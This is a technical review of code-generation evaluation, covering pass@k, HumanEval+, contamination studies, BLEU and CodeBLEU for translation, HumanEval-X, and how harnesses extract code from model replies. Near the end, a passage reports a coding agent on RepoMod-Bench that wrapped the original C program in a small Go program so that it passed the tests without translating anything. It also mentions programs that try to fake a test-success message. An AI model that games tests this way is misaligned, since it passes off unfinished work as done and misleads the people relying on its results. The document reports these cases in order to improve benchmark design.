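Researchers commonly measure pass@1 either by generating a single program per problem with greedy decoding or by sampling many programs and averaging their pass rates. Liu and colleagues used both methods, sampling 200 programs per problem at each of four temperatures. The two results were usually within two points of each other, but WizardCoder-CodeLlama scored 73.2% with greedy decoding and 61.6% with sampling. Phind-CodeLlama scored 71.3% and 71.6%, so which of the two models ranked higher depended on the method.

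Greedy decoding takes far less computation than averaging many samples, and it suits a model that people will run that way. Averaging better estimates how a model behaves at the temperature its users will use, and it shows how much the programs vary. Some models don't allow greedy decoding. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, used it for four OpenAI models but had to run a fifth, o3-mini, at a temperature of 1 because the service accepted no other value. They randomly sampled only one program per problem from o3-mini, so its score would probably change somewhat if they repeated the test.

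### Which k to report

For a coding assistant that shows the user one program, pass@1 is the right metric. A higher *k* makes sense only if there is a way to pick out the correct program afterwards. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the unit tests to select a program, but only 44.5% when they selected the one with the highest average log-probability per token. A user without tests would therefore get a success rate much closer to pass@1 than to pass@100.

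Even a few tests can make a large *k* useful. On introductory problems from APPS, a set of programming-contest and interview questions, 4.1% of Codex's programs were correct. Sampling 1,000 programs per problem and keeping only those that passed the three examples in the task description raised the pass rate to 22.8%. With a poor selection method, though, more samples can make the result worse. When Kadam used a code-quality checker to help choose among samples from two Gemma models, the chosen programs passed fewer hidden tests as the number of samples grew.

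With a high *k*, pass@k also measures whether a model can produce a correct solution at all, which is useful to researchers who plan to train the model on its own successful attempts. It does not measure consistency, so some evaluators report pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time has a pass@4 of 99.99% but a pass^4 of only 66%.

This difference matters for strong models. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of 544 easy prompts, reports pass@4 of 97–98% for its top five models, so pass@4 barely distinguishes them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1, but 29.4 points behind on a version of pass^4 calculated over groups of four related prompts.

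### HumanEval+ and its extra tests

A few tests can miss serious mistakes. One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted the shared elements and then converted them to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order. The function passed every HumanEval test because the small sets in those tests happened to come out in order, but it failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

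Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to find such mistakes. For each problem, they gave ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs and asked for difficult new inputs. It produced about 30. A program then generated up to 1,000 more by making small changes that kept each input's type, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. For 83 of the problems, the team wrote conditions that an input must satisfy, such as being positive, and discarded inputs that broke them. The harness runs the model's program and a reference solution on every input and compares their outputs.

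The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has the same 164 problems but an average of 764.1 tests for each. Liu and colleagues count an average of 9.6 per problem in the original, though four problems with more than 100 random checks raise that average. Almost every score was lower on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval.

| Model | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval+, greedy | HumanEval, sampled | HumanEval+, sampled |
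|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | not tested | not tested |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 61.6% | 54.5% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 69.4% | 62.5% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| Code Llama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 52.0% | 43.1% |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% | 32.2% | 27.8% |

GPT-4 lost 12.2 points because 20 of the 145 programs that passed the original tests failed the new ones. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* reports that a manual check of programs from six models found only 19 wrong ones among those that passed. Reading code evidently misses many mistakes that thorough testing finds. Liu and colleagues note that some docstrings don't say how a function should treat unusual inputs, so a few of the extra failures may be unfair.

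Liu and colleagues also report that the extra tests changed the ranking. Neither WizardCoder nor Phind beat ChatGPT on HumanEval, but both did on HumanEval+. Phind's result is fairly convincing because it led ChatGPT by 3.7 points with greedy decoding and 4.5 with sampling. WizardCoder led by 1.2 points, or two problems, with greedy decoding. With sampling it was 8 points behind, even though its score was the best from four temperatures and ChatGPT was run at only one. The paper mentions two other reversals, among much weaker models, and in each the new leader is ahead by one problem.

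Most of the benefit comes from a small number of well-chosen tests. The team also made a reduced version with about 16 tests per problem, chosen partly because they caught wrong programs from other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this version, less than two points above its score on the full set. Tests chosen only to run every branch of the reference solution were much less effective, and GPT-4 scored 86.0% on them.

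### Errors in the reference solutions

While writing their own solutions, Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the faulty solutions, which checks whether a date is valid, rejects the 31st of every month because it combines "and" with "or" without brackets.

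A faulty reference solution like this one does less damage than a wrong answer key in MMLU. HumanEval scores programs by running tests, so a correct program can pass even if the reference solution is wrong, as long as no test contains the same mistake. The original tests included no date that exposed this fault, so both the reference solution and correct programs passed. Such errors matter more when evaluators use the reference solution to generate new tests or to measure similarity. EvalPlus would have marked correct programs wrong if the team had not first rewritten all the solutions.

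### Contamination

HumanEval spread quickly after its release. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub for each HumanEval prompt and found at least 43 matches for each, with a median of 99. *The Stack* (2022), which introduced a large corpus of openly licensed code, reports exact copies of HumanEval prompts in every Python subset its team used for training.

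Training data can contain a benchmark's solutions as well as its prompts. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, compared each reference solution with stretches of code in two training corpora, the Pile and The Stack. They measured similarity in the text and, using a plagiarism detector, in the program's structure, which stays the same when variables are renamed. They found perfect matches for 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions in the Pile and 18.9% in The Stack, even though The Stack's makers had tried to filter out the benchmark. The earlier search of the Pile for HumanEval's question text found less than 1%, but a search for exact wording would miss a solution that appeared without its docstring.

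When Riddell and colleagues removed the matched problems, StarCoderBase's score fell from 30.5% to 22.6%, so the model must have solved about 64% of the removed problems. Memorisation could explain this, but the removed problems may also have been easier, since easy problems often have short, obvious solutions that many programmers have written independently. Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, also did far better on its matched problems. The two models' matched problems overlapped heavily, so the researchers could not use one model to check whether the other's were easier.

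*The Fault in our Stars* (2024) reports almost no copies of HumanEval's reference solutions in programs written by SantaCoder, StarCoder and WizardCoder, and concludes that the benchmark had not contaminated these models. It found more copies in programs from CodeGen-2.5 and the most in those from GPT-3.5. A model can benefit from a solution in its training data without reproducing it, so these results are consistent with those of Riddell and colleagues.

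Contamination can also come through synthetic data, which developers produce by having one model write training problems for another. Matton and colleagues found many close equivalents of HumanEval problems in evol-instruct, a popular synthetic dataset. Adding this dataset to one model's training raised the model's HumanEval score by 9% but did not change its score on LBPP, a set of 161 new problems that the team commissioned. The dataset may contain disguised copies of HumanEval problems, or just provide a lot of practice at this narrow type of problem.

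Scores on LBPP were generally much lower. Mistral Large had the highest HumanEval score of 28 models, at 92%, but scored 50% on LBPP and came fifth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first, with 64%. As with MMLU-CF, the drops don't measure contamination, because the team deliberately chose hard problems. The changes in rank are better evidence of contamination, but harder problems could also change the order.

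The clearest evidence of memorisation dates from November 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models on HumanEval problems and let each model keep writing after it had finished its answer. It counted another problem as leaked only if the model then wrote out that problem's full signature, docstring and reference solution, none of which had been in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval this way, MiMo-V2.5-Base 73.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1% and Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%. After answering one problem, ERNIE continued with the next four in order and copied a misspelling of "example".

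ERNIE scored 100% on HumanEval, and MiMo scored 98.78%. When the researchers marked every leaked problem wrong, the scores fell to 3.66% and 25.76%. The original scores therefore provide almost no evidence of programming ability. The lower scores don't estimate it either, because a model that has memorised an easy problem might well have solved it anyway. By the same measure, only 6.1% of HumanEval+ leaked from ERNIE, but this is weak evidence that ERNIE hadn't memorised the problems. HumanEval+ uses the same problems with rewritten reference solutions, so a model that has memorised an original solution will rarely match the new one.

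### Scores in 2025 and 2026

HumanEval no longer separates the best models. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, frontier models score 95% or more, and most of their failures come from faults in the dataset. A model that scores 95% fails only about eight problems. Kadam thinks HumanEval+ is probably contaminated too, and that the strongest models are close to the maximum score on it.

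Researchers still use both benchmarks, often to compare ways of prompting a model rather than to rank the best models. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) compared five prompting methods on six Python benchmarks, including HumanEval, using models ranging from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to GPT-5. Jadhav and colleagues ran HumanEval+ with 27 combinations of instructions. Using the same problems and model throughout removes some of the uncertainty, as it does with MMLU.

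But contamination can distort even these comparisons. Kadam tested ten techniques for improving code quality. Almost all of them lowered the HumanEval+ result on the two models with the highest initial scores, in one case by 9.94 points. On problems from contests held after the models' training ended, none of the techniques changed the pass rate by more than the margin of error. This may be because a familiar prompt helps a model reproduce a solution it has memorised, and extra instructions disrupt this without making the model worse at programming.

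## Scoring a code translation: CodeXGLUE and HumanEval-X

Code translation starts from a working program, so the evaluator already knows what the output should do. CodeXGLUE compares the output's text with a known good translation, while HumanEval-X runs tests on the output. The two methods often rank the same two models differently.

### CodeXGLUE and its translation task

CodeXGLUE is a suite of ten tasks built from 14 datasets. Six are code-to-code tasks: spotting functions that do the same thing, detecting security flaws, filling in a hidden word, completing a line, repairing a bug, and translating between programming languages. The other four are searching for code that matches a query, writing code from a description, describing code in English, and translating documentation between human languages. CodeXGLUE uses different metrics for different tasks, so a "CodeXGLUE score" means little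 unless the paper reporting it names the task.

The translation task draws on four open-source projects, Lucene, POI, JGit and Antlr, which developers wrote in Java and later ported to C#. The two versions have similar folders and names, so software could pair methods (functions that belong to a class) by looking for the same signature in classes with the same or similar names. The team then removed duplicates, empty methods and pairs whose shared tokens came to less than a third of the length. That left 11,800 pairs, of which 500 are for development and 1,000 for testing. The Java methods average about 39 tokens and the C# ones about 46.

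The rule about shared tokens probably favours text comparison, because it removes the methods that the C# developers had rewritten most freely. The data is also repetitive. In *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Translation*, Jiao, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained CodeT5, a small code model, on the Java-to-C# pairs, and 681 of its 1,000 test translations matched the reference exactly. More than a quarter of the pairs, in both the training and test sets, follow a single pattern for handling HTTP requests and differ only in the type of request. CodeT5 got all of these right, so it can have matched at most about 57% of the remaining pairs.

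Some answers also depend on what a project's developers happened to call a class in C#. A model can learn these names from the training pairs, but one given only a prompt may use a different, sensible name and score lower as a result.

Lu and colleagues report three metrics for their baselines. Exact match is the share of outputs identical to the reference, and the other two measure overlap with the reference.

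| System | Java to C#: BLEU | Exact match | CodeBLEU | C# to Java: BLEU | Exact match | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | 18.54 | 0% | – | 18.69 | 0% | – |
| Phrase-based statistical translation | 43.53 | 12.5% | 42.71 | 40.06 | 16.1% | 43.48 |
| Transformer | 55.84 | 33.0% | 63.74 | 50.47 | 37.9% | 61.59 |
| RoBERTa (code) | 77.46 | 56.1% | 83.07 | 71.99 | 57.9% | 80.18 |
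| CodeBERT | 79.92 | 59.0% | 85.10 | 72.14 | 58.0% | 79.41 |

Copying the Java method unchanged scores 18.54 BLEU, so a BLEU score near 20 on this task may reflect no translation. Jiao and colleagues found that copying scored about 90 on one set of Java-to-C++ translations where only keywords and similar tokens had to change. On CodeXGLUE's repair task, copying the faulty method scored 78.06 BLEU on short methods, more than any of the three trained systems, even though it fixed nothing. Lu and colleagues rank repair systems by exact match instead.

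The official ranking for translation uses CodeBLEU averaged over both directions, and CodeBERT ranks first with 82.26. From C# to Java, however, RoBERTa has the higher CodeBLEU, while CodeBERT has the higher BLEU and exact match. All three gaps are below one point, so they are weak evidence of which model is better in that direction.

### The formulas for BLEU and CodeBLEU

BLEU compares n-grams, which are sequences of *n* neighbouring tokens. The usual version uses sequences of one to four tokens:

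BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a common token doesn't raise the score. BP is the brevity penalty, which keeps a model from scoring well with a short fragment that matches the reference. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* and *c* are the lengths of the reference and the output in tokens. Papers usually report the result multiplied by 100.

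Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, argued that BLEU neglects the syntax and meaning of code, while exact match is too strict because it rejects correct programs written differently. Their metric is a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_w + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df

The weights add up to 1, and evaluators normally set each to 0.25. BLEU_w is BLEU with extra weight on the language's keywords, such as `return`. Match_ast compares the programs' syntax trees, which record how statements and expressions nest, by measuring how many of the reference's subtrees the output contains. Match_df does the same for data flow, the links that show which values each variable depends on.

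### A wrong translation that outscores a correct one

Suppose the source is a Java method that returns the larger of two numbers. Here are an invented C# reference and two possible outputs.

```
Reference:  int Max(int a, int b) { if (a > b) return a; return b; }
Output 1:   int Max(int a, int b) { if (a < b) return a; return b; }
Output 2:   int Max(int a, int b) { return a > b ? a : b; }
```

Output 1 has one wrong token, which makes it return the smaller number. Output 2 is correct and uses C#'s conditional operator instead of an `if` statement.

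| | Output 1 (wrong) | Output 2 (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens found in the reference | 22 of 23 | 18 of 20 |
| Two-token sequences | 20 of 22 | 14 of 19 |
| Three-token sequences | 18 of 21 | 10 of 18 |
| Four-token sequences | 16 of 20 | 7 of 17 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.861 |
| BLEU | 87.9 | 53.7 |

CodeBLEU ranks the outputs in the same order. Swapping `>` for `<` normally leaves the shape of the syntax tree and the data flow unchanged, so Output 1 gets full marks for both and scores at least 94 with equal weights. Output 2 could score at most 88, even with full marks for everything except plain BLEU. Output 1 would fail the single test `Max(2, 5) == 5`, which Output 2 would pass.

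The BLEU score also depends on how the software splits code into tokens. Jiao and colleagues noticed that their BLEU calculation was treating `Array.sort()` as one token, so they inserted spaces between all the tokens before calculating the score. If the software splits the example above only at existing spaces, Output 1 scores 80.0 and Output 2 scores 38.5. BLEU scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if the code was split the same way in both.

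### How well overlap tracks correctness

The BLEU scores of Codex's correct and incorrect HumanEval programs overlap heavily. Chen and colleagues reported that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones and concluded that a rise in BLEU may not mean that more programs work.

Overlap with a reference program might be a better guide to correctness in translation than it was for Codex, because a translator has a program to follow, while Codex wrote from English descriptions that leave a great deal of freedom. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*. They compared 11 translation systems by CodeBLEU and by computational accuracy, the share of translated programs that give the same outputs as the source program on the test inputs. In practice, they counted a translation as correct if it passed all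 the benchmark's tests, so with one attempt per item the measure works like pass@1.

Translations that passed the tests had higher CodeBLEU scores on average than those that failed. The difference was 16 to 28 points for older systems trained specifically on code, but only 9.5 to 13 points for systems based on large language models. CodeBLEU is therefore some indication of correctness, but a weaker one for the kind of model that people now use. Using it to compare systems can also be badly misleading. StructCoder passed the tests on 19% of its translations and UniTrans on 94%, yet their CodeBLEU scores were close.

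Jiao and colleagues found similar disagreements on their own benchmark, G-TransEval. It has 400 functions in each of five languages, all with tests, and sorts them into four types by what the translator has to change:

- tokens, such as keywords (125 functions)
- syntax, such as the form of a loop (125)
- library calls (125)
- the algorithm itself (25)

The table compares two language models on the functions that involve library calls. CA stands for computational accuracy.

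| Direction | GPT-3.5: BLEU | StarCoderBase: BLEU | GPT-3.5: CA | StarCoderBase: CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to Python | 53.8 | 62.5 | 94.4% | 88.8% |
| Python to Java | 74.5 | 85.1 | 85.6% | 73.6% |
| C++ to Java | 83.5 | 88.3 | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| JavaScript to Java | 73.9 | 86.1 | 87.2% | 60.8% |

In every row, StarCoderBase has the higher BLEU, but GPT-3.5 translates more functions correctly. The paper gives 24 such comparisons, covering six directions and four types, and the two measures rank the models in opposite order in 16 of them. GPT-3.5's BLEU may be lower because its translations depart further from the reference's wording. Any explanatory text that the harness left around the code would also lower it.

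Overlap scores can also hide how much harder one set of items is than another. When CodeT5 translated Java into C++, its BLEU was 94.1 on functions that needed only token changes and 83.7 on those with library calls. Its computational accuracy on the same two groups fell from 90.4% to 48.0%.

### The case for overlap scores

Overlap scores are quick to compute and don't require code that runs. This is an advantage for CodeXGLUE, whose methods come from large projects and often call classes defined elsewhere. To test one of them, an evaluator would have to build the surrounding project and write suitable tests. An overlap score needs only the reference translation, and it avoids the risk of running untrusted code.

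Overlap scores also give partial credit, so they can still rise when a model's pass rate is close to zero and tests may not show whether it is improving. *CodeForge-MA* (Gu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used CodeBLEU this way during development, as a smoother sign of whether training was going well, but never to choose between models. In its results on writing and repairing code, CodeBLEU ranked six small models in the same order as pass@1. Their pass@1 scores ranged from 13.6% to 31.0%, and overlap scores are more likely to rank models correctly when the models differ that much.

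Ren and colleagues asked programmers to rate the quality of outputs on three tasks, including translation, and CodeBLEU correlated with the ratings better than BLEU or exact match did. A programmer who plans to correct a translation by hand may well prefer Output 1 above, which needs one character changed, to a program that is wrong throughout. But a high quality rating doesn't show that the code works, and the programmer would first have to notice the error.

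Tests are much better than overlap for showing that one model translates more accurately than another. Overlap is reasonable for tracking a single model through training, or when nobody can run the code.

### How HumanEval-X sets up a translation

HumanEval-X uses short functions that need no surrounding project, which makes testing practical. Zheng and colleagues rewrote each of HumanEval's 164 Python problems, along with its solution and tests, by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. The five languages together give 820 solutions and 20 translation directions.

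The model receives the function declaration and solution in the source language, followed by the declaration in the target language. In simplified form, a translation from Python to Java looks like this:

```
def greatest_common_divisor(a, b):
    while b:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a

public int greatestCommonDivisor(int a, int b) {
```

The model must write the rest of the Java method. The prompt leaves out the docstring because a model could otherwise solve the problem from that description without using the Python code. This safeguard is only partial, because the name of this function already reveals the task and a model that has memorised HumanEval may recognise the solution.

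The target declaration specifies the function's name and the types of its inputs and output, so the tests can call it. Without it, a model could write sound code that fails because it uses a different type from the tests. Fan and colleagues examined 570 failed translations of single functions and found that 49% had problems such as type errors and undefined names, most often a wrong function signature. Another 27% had faulty logic. Supplying the declaration should prevent many of the signature errors, so it probably raises the score.

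The tests also had to allow for differences between languages. Python's `bin` function puts "0b" in front of a binary number and Java's equivalent does not, so the expected answers in the Java tests have no prefix. Python rounds a half to the nearest even number, which turns 2.5 into 2, while the other languages follow different rules. Zheng and colleagues changed the expected answers to match each language's rounding.

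This is fairer to a model that uses the target language's normal functions, but it relaxes the requirement that both programs behave alike. A translation can pass even if it rounds some numbers differently from the source. A strict reading of computational accuracy would count that as an error, and the difference would matter to a company moving its billing software to a new language.

### Results by direction

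Zheng and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and applied the pass@k formula given earlier. The table shows pass@1 for the version of CodeGeeX with extra training in translation.

| From | To Python | To C++ | To Java | To JavaScript | To Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | – | 34.2% | 42.0% | 34.8% | 16.4% |
| C++ | 62.8% | – | 71.7% | 50.8% | 16.7% |
| Java | 75.0% | 49.7% | – | 50.0% | 18.9% |
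| JavaScript | 67.6% | 46.9% | 56.6% | – | 16.5% |
| Go | 58.0% | 39.0% | 54.2% | 43.1% | – |

The target language matters a great deal. Translations into Python succeed 66% of the time on average, and translations into Go only 17%. The model translates 58% of Go code correctly into Python, so it can evidently follow Go but has difficulty writing it.

One reason is that the Go compiler rejects any program with an unused variable or import. If a model declares a counter and never uses it, most languages will still run the program, but in Go it fails before the first test. Zheng and colleagues found a high rate of syntax errors in Go when models wrote programs from descriptions, and suggest that this rule causes many logically correct programs to fail.

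The rule cannot be the whole explanation, because CodeGen-Multi-16B, a rival model without the extra training, scored between 28% and 34% in all four directions into Go. Go made up only 4.7% of CodeGeeX's original training code, compared with 26.7% for Python. The main dataset for its translation training contained no Go, so the team added a small amount separately. The translation training raised CodeGeeX's C++-to-Java score from 22.6% to 71.7%, but its Java-to-Go score only from 17.2% to 18.9%.

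Before the extra training, CodeGeeX wrote correct Go functions 14.4% of the time from a description, but 9.6% of the time when it had a working Python solution to translate. A source program can evidently lead a model to write code that is invalid in the target language.

Zheng and colleagues also report a negative correlation between opposite directions: a model that does well translating from A to B tends to do poorly from B to A. They take this as a sign that models lack a high-level understanding of how languages relate. But scores that depended only on the target language would also produce a negative correlation. Across all pairs of five languages it would be −0.25, because reversing a translation into an easy target always gives a different target. Counting each pair both ways, the fine-tuned model's published results give a correlation of about −0.2 for pass@1 and −0.4 for pass@100.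 With only ten pairs, neither is clearly different from −0.25.

Scoring by CodeBLEU would change which directions look easy. On XLCoST, a translation benchmark scored by overlap, a fine-tuned CodeGeeX got 87.1 on whole programs from Java to C++ and 73.1 from Java to Python. On HumanEval-X, the fine-tuned model passed 49.7% from Java to C++ and 75.0% from Java to Python. The benchmarks contain different programs, but a likely reason for the reversal is that Java and C++ look alike, so even a faulty translation shares a lot of text with the reference.

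### Recent results on single functions

Current models translate short functions far more reliably. Fan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on G-TransEval, which takes some of its problems from HumanEval, and averaged three runs. The model's computational accuracy was 92.9% across all 20 directions, but accuracy still varied with the direction of translation.

| Languages | First to second | Second to first |
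|---|---|---|
| C++ and Python | 99.3% | 76.3% |
| C# and Python | 99.1% | 86.9% |
| Java and Python | 99.6% | 91.8% |
| C++ and JavaScript | 96.9% | 74.2% |
| C# and JavaScript | 96.5% | 75.4% |

C++, C# and Java programs state the type of every variable or let the compiler work it out, but Python and JavaScript programs often leave types unstated. So a model translating from Python to C++ has to infer, for instance, whether a number is an integer or a decimal and what a list contains. Fan and colleagues think this explains most of the difference. On another benchmark, TransCoder-Uni, the gap between C++-to-Python and Python-to-C++ fell from 22.9 points to 6.6. They suggest that types matter less to the result there because the programs contain fewer type annotations and more complex logic.

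A November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 93.2% on G-TransEval, slightly above DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The older model is unlikely to be better at programming. Isolated functions like these probably no longer separate capable models well, and many of the remaining failures probably depend on details such as the types that the tests expect.

Yuki, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made HumanEval-X harder by adding languages. Their version, HumanEval-X++, introduced in *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision*, has six source languages and 25 target languages. They converted the function declarations and tests with fixed rules instead of a language model, so a failed translation is less likely to be due to a conversion error.

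They then trained two small Qwen-3.5 models to translate between 25 languages. Running every attempted translation during training would have required a working compiler and test system for each language, so the team trained a second model to predict whether a translation would pass and used its predictions as the reward. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 13% on HumanEval-X++, and by 21% on moderately popular languages. The final scores came from actual tests, so the gain can't have come just from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

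HumanEval-X++ lets the evaluator include the docstring, which the original benchmark withheld. A model given the docstring can solve the problem without translating anything, so a report should state whether the prompt included it.

Passing the tests also doesn't show that a translation is fast. *TRACE* (2026) measures the running time and peak memory use of translations by 28 models, as well as the share that pass all their tests. A literal translation can be correct but slow if, for example, it uses an operation that is fast in the source language but slow in the target language.

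### Translating classes and whole repositories

In HumanEval-X, the prompt contains nearly everything the model needs to know, whereas real migration projects involve many files that depend on one another. Suppose one routine in an old program stores a temperature in a shared variable and another reads it later. A model could translate each routine correctly on its own but give each a separate copy of the variable. Both routines would pass their own tests, but the program would still give wrong results.

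Some of these problems appear as soon as a test moves from one function to a class, which is a group of functions and the data they share. Fan and colleagues tested models on ClassEval-T, a 2025 benchmark with 94 classes in Python, Java and C++. The models often produced classes that compiled, but far fewer behaved correctly. Of the 150 failed translations they examined, 71% had errors such as incorrect types, undefined names and incorrect function signatures, compared with 49% for single functions. A larger piece of code has more declarations that must agree with one another.

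Translating a whole repository also involves build instructions and outside libraries. *f2x50* (Surana and Srinivasan, 2026) collects 50 public Fortran repositories with about 6.6 million lines of code. It doesn't prescribe a target language. It checks behaviour with 561 probes, each of which should always give the same result. Of these, 446 compile the original source files with a small program that calls a particular routine, and the others use extracted or rewritten code or artificial examples.

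That is about one probe for every 11,700 lines, and the 446 direct probes cover only 131 routines. HumanEval, by comparison, has several tests for a function of a few lines. A migration could pass every probe in f2x50 and still contain many errors, so its score is better evidence about the routines tested than about the whole repository.

*RepoMod-Bench* (2026) tests a translated program through the same interface its users see. The paper describes a problem that cannot arise when a model only has to complete a function. Some agents used the original program, which they had access to. When asked to translate jq, a command-line tool for processing data, from C to Go, one agent wrote a small Go program that ran the original C version. Such a wrapper can pass every test of behaviour because it still runs the original program.

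The benchmark's instructions now forbid running or wrapping the original program, on penalty of a 0% score. Under them, a partial but genuine translation is worth more than a wrapper that passes all the tests. Enforcing this requires a person or other software to check how the new program produces its answers, as well as running the tests.

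## Getting the program out of the model's reply

Before running any tests, the harness has to turn the model's reply into a file that Python or a compiler will accept. Mistakes at this stage have changed measured accuracy by more than 30 percentage points for the same replies.

### Building the test file

For the invented `second_largest` problem, a finished file might look like this:

```
from typing import List

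def second_largest(numbers: List[int]) -> int:
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]

def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([4, 9, 7]) == 7
    assert candidate([5, 5, 3]) == 3

check(second_largest)
```

The import and the first `def` line come from the prompt, and the `return` line comes from the model. The benchmark supplies the `check` function, and the harness adds the last line, which runs the tests.

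*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives even instruction-tuned models the HumanEval prompts without a chat template and appends the continuation to the prompt. The harness must keep the spaces at the start of the continuation, because without them the first new line falls outside the function and Python rejects a correct program.

**Code fences.** A model that receives a chat prompt often puts its program in a code fence, and the backticks cause a syntax error in Python. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a severe case from a test of correcting faulty programs. Two fine-tuned versions of a model had learned to write fences, which the original never did. When the harness ran their programs as written, only 12–13% of one version's and 2–3% of the other's passed on the HumanEval+ part of the test, though both versions beat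 the original on the rest. The researchers' first fix missed some fences because it looked for them only at the start of a line.

If a reply contains several fenced blocks, the harness has to choose one. Taking the last block fails when the model ends with an example of how to call the function, and taking the first fails when the model begins by quoting the question. *TREAT* (2025) takes the block if there is exactly one and otherwise has a second language model find the program. The second model can handle untidy replies, but it might correct a mistake as it copies the code, and a wrong program would then pass.

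JSON causes a different problem because it represents each line break in a program as the escape sequence `\n`. Jadhav and colleagues found that models sometimes escaped line breaks twice, which brought pass rates close to zero until the harness converted them back.

A chat reply usually repeats the function's opening line, which is already in the prompt. In Java, joining the prompt and the reply then puts one method inside another, and the file won't compile. Deng and colleagues remove any prompt text that the reply repeats. A cruder rule keeps only the first function in the reply, so the test may run on a helper function instead of the answer.

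If the harness runs a chat reply without the prompt's import line, a correct function that uses `List` can fail before the first test. Importing common libraries for every program causes the opposite error, because a function that uses `math.sqrt` without importing `math` would pass the tests but fail for a user.

A stop sequence is a string that ends generation, such as a new line followed by `def`. This example cuts off any helper function that a correct program defines below the main one. In a chat reply, it can end the text before any code appears, because the main function itself starts with `def` on a new line.

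A length limit that is too low cuts off programs that were correct up to that point. Jadhav and colleagues allowed most of their models 512 tokens but gave o3-mini 4,096, because its hidden reasoning also counts toward the limit.

Deng and colleagues stop each program after 10 seconds. Without a time limit, a program with an endless loop would hold up the whole evaluation, but a correct program can run past the limit and fail if the machine is busy. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, the same set of programs scored 61.6% in one run and 61.2% in another because the tests for one HumanEval+ problem sometimes timed out.

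**Test call.** The last line of the example file calls the tests. Without it, Python would define the tests, never run them and finish without an error. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) describes an early scorer that could omit this call on HumanEval and so pass wrong programs. A program that exits before the tests finish can also look successful, so Fetanat's later runner requires a success message sent after the last test. That runner accepted all 421 reference solutions and rejected programs that returned nothing, exited early or tried to fake the message.

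### Eleven models and three ways to extract code

In *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format on the Evaluation*, Macedo, Tian and colleagues (2024) measured how much extraction affects code translation scores. They tested 11 open instruction-tuned models from 2023, with 1 to 46.7 billion parameters, on programs from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming-contest problems. The programs were in C, C++, Go, Java and Python, with 191 for each of the 20 pairs of source and target language, or 3,820 translations per model. Every program reads an input and prints a result, so the harness could compare printed outputs without calling a named function. Each program had only one test, so some wrong translations probably passed.

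The team's plain prompt asked for code only, but 59% of a sample of replies contained other text, and only 26% could run as written. With a shorter prompt that left out this instruction, about 60% could run as written. The shorter prompt ended with the target language and the word "Code:", which probably led the models to start with code.

Macedo and colleagues then compared three combinations of prompt and extraction on all the translations:

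- run the replies to the plain prompt as written
- use a text pattern to take the fenced code from those same replies
- change the prompt to ask for fenced code, end it with an opening fence, and use the same pattern

The table shows computational accuracy.

| Model | Plain prompt, run as written | Plain prompt, text pattern | Fenced prompt, text pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder Python 34B | 0% | 15.4% | 43.9% |
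| Magicoder-S-CL 7B | 0% | 43.1% | 43.3% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 18.5% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Magicoder-CL 7B | 0% | 32.0% | 37.3% |
| WizardCoder Python 13B | 0.1% | 27.6% | 36.2% |
| WizardCoder Python 7B | 10.1% | 15.8% | 34.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 5.2% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 18.3% | 1.8% | 33.3% |
| WizardCoder 3B | 0.6% | 29.9% | 32.3% |
| WizardCoder 1B | 0.0% | 17.3% | 18.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.3% | 35.6% | 0% |
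| Average | 4.9% | 21.0% | 31.9% |

(The paper's text twice gives 35.7% as an average accuracy, but its table shows that this is the share of programs that compiled with the plain prompt and the pattern.)

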